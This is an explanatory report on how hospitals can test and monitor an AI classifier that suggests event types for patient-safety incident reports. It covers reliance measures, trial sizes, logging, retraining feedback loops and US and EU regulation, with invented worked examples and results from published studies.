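The workload ratings come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration from 0 to 100. Time also needs measuring because the interface may not save any. Wang and colleagues could pool only three clinical studies that measured time, and found no overall difference.

The team should also calculate the reliance measures for the group that sees no suggestions. In that group, "over-reliance" is the share of reports for which people choose one of the classifier's wrong options without having seen it. Because people and classifiers make some of the same mistakes, only the increase above this share in the group that sees suggestions is an effect of the display.

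Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used only the final choice, as the formulas above do. Another ten also used the answer each person gave before seeing the suggestion. These experiments measured the share of wrong answers that people corrected when the AI was right, and the share of right answers they kept when it was wrong. The dermatologists described earlier corrected 10% and kept 86%. In the remaining two experiments, researchers assessed whether the AI's influence on each decision was helpful or harmful.

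Recording a person's own answer before showing the suggestions makes it possible to tell whether a suggestion changed their choice or only matched it. A reporter who would have chosen "medication related" anyway does not count as over-relying when the screen suggests it. But asking for an answer first changes how people use the suggestions, so the trial would no longer test the interface that the hospital plans to install. The group without suggestions provides a similar check without changing the other displays.

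The rate of over-reliance depends as much on the denominator as on the definition. The dermatologists gave up 82 right answers after wrong advice from the AI. That is 14% of the judgements in which only they were right, but 4% of the 1,953 in which they and the AI initially disagreed. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for over-reliance that uses the larger denominator. A hospital that compares its results with published ones should check which denominator each study used.

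### Reading a table of results

In this invented example, each display is tested with 1,000 reports. The first option is right for 750, the second for 100 and neither for 150.

| | Classifier alone | No suggestion | One option | Two options | Two options, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 79.0% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 24% | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 20% | 10% | 11% | 6% |
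| Right second option chosen | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Right type found outside both options | 0 of 150 | 70 of 150 | 50 of 150 | 40 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Median time | – | 48 s | 35 s | 38 s | 52 s |
| Workload | – | 41 | 35 | 36 | 42 |

People shown two options with explanations were the most accurate, seven points above people alone and four above the classifier, but they also had the highest over-reliance. Compared with two plain options, the explanations led to 35 more right answers on the 750 reports whose first option was right, and 20 fewer on the other 250. The net gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance. The rise in over-reliance from 46% to 60% is too large to be chance, at least if the decisions are independent.

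Showing a second option raised accuracy by one point. People who saw two options correctly chose the second one 25 more times than people who saw only the first, but they found the right answer outside both options ten fewer times and wrongly rejected the first option five more times. Showing two options raised accuracy by 5.5 points over showing no suggestion, but most of that gain came from the first option, so someone who compared only those two conditions would have given the second option too much credit.

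A hospital with this classifier might still choose the explained options if it cared only about accuracy. But the ranking would reverse with the 2024 classifier on all the maternity reports, where the first option is right for about 55% of them and neither option is right for 38%. If people behaved as they do in the table, accuracy would be 65.2% with no suggestion, 64.9% with one option, 63.7% with two and 63.0% with explanations. The team should therefore publish the reliance measures with the accuracy, so others can recalculate the result for their own classifier.

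### More agreement or better judgement

*On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) points out that if an AI is usually right, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that they have become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), for example, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right about 12 and wrong about four. Some people saw only the overall advice. Others also saw either the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, or a written explanation, or both.

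| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The fuller display raised accuracy by five points, but people followed right advice more often by 9.6 points and wrong advice more often by 8.4, which is close to what would happen if they had just agreed more with everything. If people followed the advice on an extra 10% of listings, whether it was right or wrong, they would gain 7.5 points on the three-quarters of listings where it was right and lose 2.5 on the rest, so accuracy would rise by five points without any improvement in judgement.

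Someone who accepted all the AI's advice would have been right 75% of the time, eight percentage points more than the best group.

The fall in rejected wrong advice between these two groups could be due to chance, since each group made only 240 decisions on wrong advice. Across all the groups, people who saw separate assessments rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not, a statistically significant difference. The difference came from listings where the two assessments agreed. Showing the assessments on those listings reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the model was no more likely to be right on them. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

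A rough measure of how well people judge advice is the rate at which they follow right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, this gap was 11.6 points with the overall advice and 12.8 with the fuller display, so it hardly changed. In the invented table, it shrinks from 43 points with two plain options to 34 with explanations, while accuracy rises.

With incident reports, it is even easier to mistake agreement for judgement. Reporters have more than two categories to choose from, unlike the car buyers, so a reporter who rejects a wrong option may still pick another wrong one. Following wrong options more often therefore lowers overall accuracy less, which makes it harder to notice.

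### Where the accuracy goes

A team that finds a shortfall will want to know whether people follow the classifier too often overall or follow it on the wrong reports. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to calculate each problem's contribution to the shortfall. They define reliance as how often people choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

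Take 100 invented reports on which the reporter's own answer differs from the classifier's first option:

| Narrative | Reports | Classifier right | Reporter right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 42 | 12 |
| Vague | 40 | 10 | 22 |

The calculation compares four scores:

1. The baseline is the score from always using the better source. Here that is the classifier, with 52 right answers.
2. The benchmark is the best score available from choosing between the two sources case by case. Following the classifier on clear narratives and the reporter on vague ones gives 42 + 22, or 64.
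3. The actual score depends on what reporters do. Suppose they follow the classifier on 50 of the clear reports and 20 of the vague ones. They can then expect 53 right answers.
4. The last score is the best result for someone who also follows the classifier on 70 reports but picks them well. Following it on all 60 clear reports and only ten vague ones gives 61.

The losses are shares of the 12 right answers that separate the benchmark from the baseline:

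reliance loss = (64 − 61) ÷ 12 = 25%

discrimination loss = (61 − 53) ÷ 12 = 67%

These reporters follow the classifier slightly too often, on 70 reports instead of the ideal 60. A warning that made them more sceptical in general could recover at most three right answers, while helping them see which narratives are too vague for the classifier could recover eight.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to the logic questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which included a display that explained two answers. People followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and none of the explanations reduced that loss significantly. In another experiment, on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no display could have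 produced much complementarity. A hospital can run the same check in a small pilot before it pays for a full trial.

The calculation requires the answers people give on their own. For the analysts' trial, the team can take these from the analysts who saw the same reports without suggestions. The team must also group similar reports, because choosing the correct source for each narrative in hindsight would make the benchmark look too high. Guo and colleagues group similar cases and test the resulting rule on cases they have set aside. A hospital could group reports by the classifier's percentage and the length of the narrative. The method allows for only two sources, so when the team tests the two-option display, it must add the second option as a third candidate answer.

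### How many decisions the trial needs

Over-reliance can only occur on reports whose first option is wrong, so those reports determine the size of the trial. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 35%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard formula gives the number of decisions on wrong suggestions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 166

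The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. A slightly more exact formula gives about 170. If the classifier's first option is wrong for a quarter of reports, each group needs about 680 decisions, and four groups need 2,720. Detecting a fall half as large, from 50% to 42.5%, takes about four times as many decisions.

The large Canadian health system described earlier receives 34 reports a day, so it would need 80 days to collect 2,720. Analysts would need about 270 hours to label them all twice, at three minutes per label.

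The effect of showing the second option is harder to measure. In the 2024 test, that option was right for 12 of 126 reports, so only about 65 of 680 decisions would involve such a report. That is enough to detect a rise from 40% to 65% in how often people correctly choose the second option, but not a much smaller rise.

These numbers assume that every decision is independent. In practice, an analyst who accepts one wrong option without reading the narrative will probably accept the next one too, so ten decisions by one person contain less information than ten by different people. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by:

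1 + (wrong suggestions per person − 1) × correlation between one person's decisions

If each person classifies 20 reports, the first option will be wrong for five of them. A correlation of 0.2 between the same person's decisions multiplies the number of decisions needed by 1.8. Each group then needs 306 decisions on wrong suggestions instead of 170, and 62 people instead of 34. In a live trial, the correlation hardly raises these numbers if reporters file only one or two reports each.

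Reusing the same few reports causes a similar problem. In the used-car experiment, people hardly differed in overall accuracy, but the listings differed greatly in difficulty. If people judged a typical listing correctly 65% of the time, they would judge a listing one standard deviation harder correctly about 42% of the time, and one that much easier about 82% of the time. A result based on a dozen reports may therefore depend on which dozen the team picked. The team should use many reports and analyse the results with a statistical model that allows for differences among people and among reports, as Mishra and colleagues did.

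The people in that experiment may still have differed in how readily they agreed with the advice. Always agreeing improves a person's accuracy when the advice is right and reduces it when the advice is wrong. These effects partly cancel out, so the accuracy figures can miss differences in over-reliance. A pilot should estimate the correlation using only decisions on wrong suggestions.

### Adding extra errors

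A team can shorten the analysts' trial by including more reports that the classifier gets wrong. If half the first options are wrong instead of a quarter, 340 decisions per group are enough. The team can then calculate accuracy for normal use by weighting the results for right and wrong first options by how often each usually occurs.

Weighting the results cannot correct for a change in people's behaviour. Analysts who notice that half the suggestions are wrong will trust the classifier less and check more carefully, so the trial will show less over-reliance and more under-reliance than the hospital would see in practice. Feedback makes this more likely, but experienced analysts can spot many errors without it.

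Extra errors also make the percentages on the screen misleading. Normally, 80 of every 100 options marked 80% are right and 20 are wrong. Raising the overall error rate from a quarter to a half triples the ratio of wrong options to right ones. Options marked 80% would then include 60 wrong ones for every 80 right ones, so they would be right only 57% of the time. A line saying that the first option is wrong for about one report in four would also be false.

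The main trial should keep the classifier's usual error rate, even though this makes the trial longer. Adding errors is more useful in a pilot, where the team wants to see quickly which wrong suggestions people accept and why.

### What ratings cannot show

Developers often start with questionnaires, which are much cheaper than a trial of this size. Questionnaires can show whether people understand the screen, find it tiring or would rather not use it, but not whether they choose the right event type, because users seldom know which of their choices were wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that people may place great trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not it is right. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed collected questionnaire ratings as well as measures of behaviour.

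Putri and colleagues published a validation of SAFE-Nurse, an Indonesian reporting system, in October 2026. On a 43-item questionnaire, the system's average score was 0.99 out of 1 for relevance and 1.00, after rounding, for clarity. Ten of the items concerned usefulness and impact, but high scores on those show only that users thought the system would be useful. A version that recommended the wrong category for every third report could have received the same scores if the users had not noticed.

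The project's next stages are a pilot and an evaluation with the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire about how easy a system is to use. Neither stage, as described, compares the categories nurses choose with reference categories. The developers could add that comparison during the pilot by recording the recommended category and the nurse's choice for each report, and having two people independently label a random sample. Head nurses' corrections cannot replace those labels, because head nurses see the AI's classification when they review a report.

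## Running the interface and checking its records

Once a hospital uses the interface daily, the event types that people choose with its help go into the hospital's records. Analysts use those records to count incidents, and developers use them to test and retrain the classifier. A wrong suggestion that nobody corrects can therefore distort the counts, the tests and the next version of the classifier.

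### Tools that analysts have used

Some existing tools help analysts after a report comes in. MedStar Health's *Patient Safety Event Report Algorithms* describes a model that combines several algorithms to find better event types for reports filed as "miscellaneous". MedStar, an American hospital group, had not yet put the model on sale and was looking for a partner to commercialise it.

When researchers built a model of this kind into a dashboard in 2020, patient safety analysts found it helpful for reviewing "miscellaneous" reports. But the analysts' thresholds for how well the model should perform before it reclassified a report varied with their role and their experience with such reports.

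Different thresholds suit different jobs, so the dashboard can let each analyst filter reports by the classifier's percentage. An analyst looking for faulty equipment may accept several wrong guesses to find one misfiled pump report, but every wrong guess makes monthly counts less accurate. The threshold for changing the official record should be the same for everyone, because otherwise the counts will depend on which analyst was on duty.

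*Artificial Intelligence-Based Incident Learning System*, by Jinia, Chapman and colleagues, describes a tool that classifies the causes of radiotherapy incidents instead of their event types. The team, mostly from a cancer centre in New York, trained the language model Llama 3.1 on 1,241 mock incidents written by staff. The categories came from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers causes such as individual errors and organisational processes. On 307 other mock incidents, the model's accuracy rose from 53% before training to 80% afterwards.

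The team then ran the model on 350 real incidents, and two experts reviewed its classifications. They agreed with 79% and were unsure about 10% because the reports contained too little information. A later summary by Jinia and colleagues gives 88% agreement on 350 incidents, possibly because it leaves out the unsure cases (79 ÷ 90 is about 88%). Both figures could overstate the model's accuracy, because the experts could see its answers when they judged them.

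The model took 31 minutes for the 350 incidents, and human review took over 10 hours. According to the later summary, the model was 29 times as fast, which would mean about 5 seconds per incident instead of two and a half minutes. A hospital that still has an expert check every answer will save much less time.

Imura and Okada (2024), in *Development of a Support System*, tried a different order with six teams of four hospital risk managers. The risk managers first entered the factors they thought had contributed to an incident, and the program then flagged which kinds of factor were missing, unclear or redundant. Teams found about 18% to 30% more factors with the program and took no longer. Each team worked both with and without the program, so practice may explain part of the gain, and a longer list of factors is not necessarily better. Still, the order also suits analysts who choose event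 types, for the reasons given earlier.

### Injury coding on a large scale

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has run a much larger system for over a decade. Every year it receives more than 200,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses, such as "slipped on wet floor and fell". Each needs codes for the worker's occupation, the kind of injury, the body part, the event and the object involved. Coding them by hand was slow and inconsistent across regions. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, says two experts coding the same narratives agreed only about 70% of the time.

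To find out whether a program could do better, the Bureau had a panel of experts recode 1,000 cases. Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, compares the program and the manual process with the panel's codes:

| Code | Program right | Manual process right |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of injury | 88.2% | 82.0% |
| Part of the body | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% |
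| Object involved | 65.8% | 62.7% |
| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% |

Both the program and the people did worst on the event code, which is the code closest to a hospital's event type. The Bureau's list of events is far longer than a hospital's 25 event types, which makes the task harder. But even with regional and national reviewers, the manual process got the event code wrong almost half the time, so adding a second or third reader does not guarantee the right category.

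The program assigns a code only when its confidence is above a threshold, and people code the rest. To set the threshold, the Bureau's staff tried values between 0 and 100% on the expert-coded cases and looked for the one that gave the best codes overall. Here is how that works with invented figures for 1,000 cases:

| Program's confidence | Cases | Program right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
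| 90% or more | 500 | 475 | 440 |
| 70–89% | 250 | 200 | 190 |
| 50–69% | 150 | 90 | 105 |
| Below 50% | 100 | 35 | 60 |

If people coded everything, they would get 795 right, and the program would get 800. With a threshold of 70%, the program codes the top two rows and people code the others, for a total of 840 correct. A threshold of 90% gives 830, and one of 50% gives 825. A hospital could set the threshold for its official records by counting correct codes in this way, instead of asking analysts which threshold they prefer.

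The Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded the program's role gradually. At first, staff used it only for review. In 2014 it assigned 26% of occupation codes and no others. It assigned no event codes in 2015 but 46% of them in 2017. By 2019 it was assigning about 85% of all codes, according to the Bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*.

### How an error gets past the analyst

Hospitals rely on the analyst to catch the reporter's mistakes. How many the analyst catches depends partly on what is on the analyst's screen.

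In this example, a classifier's first option is wrong for 246 of 1,000 reports, the rate Chen and colleagues found in their test (31 of 126). The other figures are invented. Reporters accept 60% of the wrong first options, which puts 148 errors into the records. They also accept 679 of the 754 correct ones.

One analyst reads the narrative, chooses an event type independently and catches half of the 148 errors. Another sees the same suggestion as the reporter and catches only a fifth. To keep the example simple, neither analyst changes a right event type:

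| | Independent analyst | Analyst who sees the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 74 | 30 |
| Errors left | 74 | 118 |
| Agreement with the reporter | 753 of 827 (91%) | 797 of 827 (96%) |
| Wrong event types among those agreed on | 74 of 753 (9.8%) | 118 of 797 (14.8%) |

A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would prefer the second arrangement, although it leaves 44 more errors.

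The value of an analyst's confirmation depends on how much more often the analyst confirms right event types than wrong ones:

strength of the evidence = share of right event types confirmed ÷ share of wrong event types confirmed

This ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, for the independent analyst and 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, for the analyst who sees the suggestion. Multiplying the odds before the review by the ratio gives the odds after it. When a reporter has accepted an option, the odds that it is right are 679 to 148, or 4.6 to 1. Confirmation by the independent analyst raises these odds to 9.2 to 1, but confirmation by the other analyst raises them only to 5.7 to 1. If an analyst confirmed everything, the ratio would be 1 and the confirmation would provide no evidence.

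The problem is worse when the classifier doesn't cover every event type. Across all the maternity reports, its first option would be wrong for about 451 in 1,000. At the same rates of acceptance and correction, 135 errors would remain after an independent review and 216 after a review with the suggestion on screen.

A hospital can check its own analysts by randomly sampling 200 reports for which the reporter and analyst chose the same category, and having someone who sees neither choice label them again. If 30 of the shared choices were wrong, the error rate among such reports is 15%, give or take 5 percentage points.

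### When suggestions become labels

Developers often score a classifier by how often its first option matches the recorded event type. This check can overstate accuracy if the recorded types are the reporters' choices. In the same 1,000 reports, the first option matches 679 right choices and 148 wrong ones, so the classifier's measured accuracy is 83%, while its real accuracy is 75%.

Before the launch, measured accuracy would have been lower than real accuracy. Suppose reporters who saw no suggestions picked the same category as the classifier's first option for 603 reports where it was right, and happened to make the same mistake as the classifier on 59 others. Measured accuracy would then have been 66%. It would rise by more than 16 points when the interface went live, even though the classifier had not changed. The more people over-rely on the suggestions, the more accurate the classifier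 seems, and if they accepted every first option, its measured accuracy would be 100%.

Calibration checks have the same weakness. In the earlier example of an overconfident classifier, the screen showed an average of 92% for options that were right only 80% of the time. If reporters accept 95% of the right options and 60% of the wrong ones, the records will match 88% of these options (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60). The reliability table will then show a gap of 4 percentage points, although the classifier is still overconfident by 12.

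Retraining on these records teaches the classifier its own mistakes. Suppose it wrongly assigns 60 of 100 omission reports to "care coordination or communication", reporters accept 60% of those suggestions, and analysts, who also see the suggestions, correct a fifth of the accepted errors. About 29 of the 100 omissions then enter the archive as coordination problems, and the next version of the classifier learns from them as if they were correct. It may suggest the wrong event type more often, or show a higher percentage for it.

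The hospital's category counts may also shift after the launch, even if care doesn't change. For example, analysts could see omissions fall and coordination problems rise. The experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found a similar shift in the themes that people assigned with GPT-4's help. How quickly the shift would build up in a hospital depends on how often people accept wrong options and how often the team retrains the classifier.

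### Withholding suggestions from a random sample

The best protection is to keep collecting labels that the classifier's suggestions haven't influenced. Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the program on them. In the two-option interface, the form could select 5% of reports at random, run the classifier in the background and show the reporter only the full list of event types. Two analysts would then label each report independently, without seeing the reporter's choice or the classifier's options.

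In a health system that receives 34 reports a day, this gives about 620 reports a year. At three minutes per label, the analysts need 62 hours to label each report twice. If the first option is right for 75% of the sample, that figure is accurate to within about 3.4 percentage points. A quarter has about 155 reports, so a drop from one quarter to the next has to be about 10 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

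The form must select at random which reports get no suggestions. If it withheld suggestions only when the classifier was unsure, or let reporters choose whether to see them, the sample would not represent the other reports.

The team can also use the sample to keep testing the interface after the trial ends. They compare these reporters' choices with the settled labels to measure accuracy without suggestions, then do the same for a random sample of reports filed with suggestions. If the two groups are equally accurate a year later, the interface no longer improves the choice of event type.

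Withholding suggestions does little harm. If suggestions raise accuracy by 5 percentage points, withholding them from the 620 reports will add 31 wrong event types, most of which the two analysts will correct. A hospital that wants every reporter to have suggestions can hide them from only the analysts who label the sample. It can still measure the classifier's real accuracy, but it can't compare reporters who see suggestions with those who don't.

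The team should preferably train the classifier on labels that analysts chose independently. It should not discard every report on which someone accepted a suggestion, because the remaining reports would mostly be ones on which the classifier was wrong or the reporter distrusted it. The team should keep the current year's sample for testing and move it into the training data only when a newer sample has replaced it.

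### What to log

None of these checks will work unless the system stores more than the final event type. For each report, it should record:

- the narrative as it stood when the classifier ran, and any later edits
- the versions of the classifier, its instructions and the list of event types
- the probability of every event type, including those not shown
- the options, percentages and explanations on the reporter's screen, or the fact that the form withheld them
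- the reporter's choice, the time it took, and whether the reporter opened the full list
- what the analyst could see before choosing, and what the analyst chose
- every later change to the event type, with its date and reason

Keeping the original narrative matters most in a system like SAFE-Nurse, where a language model tidies the text before the nurse confirms a category. If the hospital keeps only the tidied version, nobody can check whether the model removed a detail that pointed to a different category. It is just as important to record what the analyst's screen showed, because otherwise the team cannot tell whether an analyst confirmed a category independently or after seeing the suggestion.

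Some warning signs appear in the log before anyone has labelled a report. If reporters accept the first option more often while the classifier's percentages stay the same, they may be checking less carefully. A rise in "none of these" responses may mean a new kind of incident has appeared. The team can check both figures weekly, along with the share of reports in each event type and the number of abandoned forms.

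Reporters may reasonably worry that a hospital will use such a log to judge them. Where reporting is voluntary, this worry could lead them to submit fewer reports, so the hospital should promise to use the log only to evaluate the interface and should limit who can see individual records.

### Changes that should prompt a review

Some changes call for a review even before any figure moves. For example, in the 2020 survey, Bureau of Labor Statistics staff manually coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and common. They later added covid cases to the training data, and the program assigned about 92% of all codes for 2021 and 2022. For 2023, the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury codes. Some older training cases did not fit the new codes well, and the share of codes the program assigned fell to 81%.

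That fall was fairly harmless because people coded the cases that scored below the program's confidence threshold. A threshold does not help when the program gives a high confidence score to a kind of case that was not in its training data. Selecting covid cases by keyword avoided that risk, and a hospital could select reports that name a new drug or device in the same way.

A hospital should also review the classifier when it adds or redefines an event type, redesigns the form, or extends the interface to new wards. Categories can change even before launch, as when Putri and colleagues reorganised SAFE-Nurse's incident categories and severity grades after experts commented on the system. After such a change, old labels may no longer mean the same thing, and analysts have to relabel a sample under the new definitions.

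The team should also review any new version of the classifier. If an outside company hosts the language model, the company may replace it without the hospital doing anything, so the contract should fix the version or require notice. Before switching, the team should run the new model on its latest doubly labelled sample and recalculate the percentages and thresholds.

The hospital should also decide in advance when to turn the suggestions off. It could turn them off if the first option's accuracy falls 10 percentage points below its level at launch, or if reporters who see suggestions do worse than those who don't. Reporting can continue as long as the event type menu works without the classifier.

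### Which rules apply

A classifier that only proposes event types appears to fall outside both the US rules for medical devices and the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. Its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software for advising health professionals is exempt. Exempt software does not analyse medical images or signals. It uses medical information to support recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and lets the professional independently review the basis for them.

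An event type is a label on an incident record and doesn't recommend anything about a patient's care, so the classifier should not need this exemption. That could change if the program also gave clinical advice, such as telling the nurse to watch for signs of an overdose. The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

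Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, only software that listed several options could be exempt from the device rules. Critics said this made developers "engineer artificial choice", according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a list, ranked or not, can still be exempt. The FDA also intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. These rules therefore give developers of an event-type interface no reason to show a second option unless it helps people choose.

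According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of over-reliance (which the Act calls automation bias), interpret the output correctly and override it.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page defines two groups of high-risk systems. The first consists of products, and safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU product law. An incident form is not normally part of such a product. The second consists of the uses listed in Annex III, which include classifying emergency calls but not classifying incident reports that hospital staff write after an event. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 53* explains that, even within the listed areas, a system that sorts incoming documents into categories can be exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs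 a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

A hospital in the EU could bring the classifier under the high-risk rules by using it to evaluate the staff named in reports, because Annex III also covers AI used in employment. Organisations that use any AI system must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed this duty but did not remove it. Training on the interface could cover when its suggestions are wrong and how to reject them.

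Complying with Article 14 would not be enough to prevent over-reliance anyway. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A hospital controls much of that context, including whether analysts see the suggestion before choosing a category and how many reports they review in a day.
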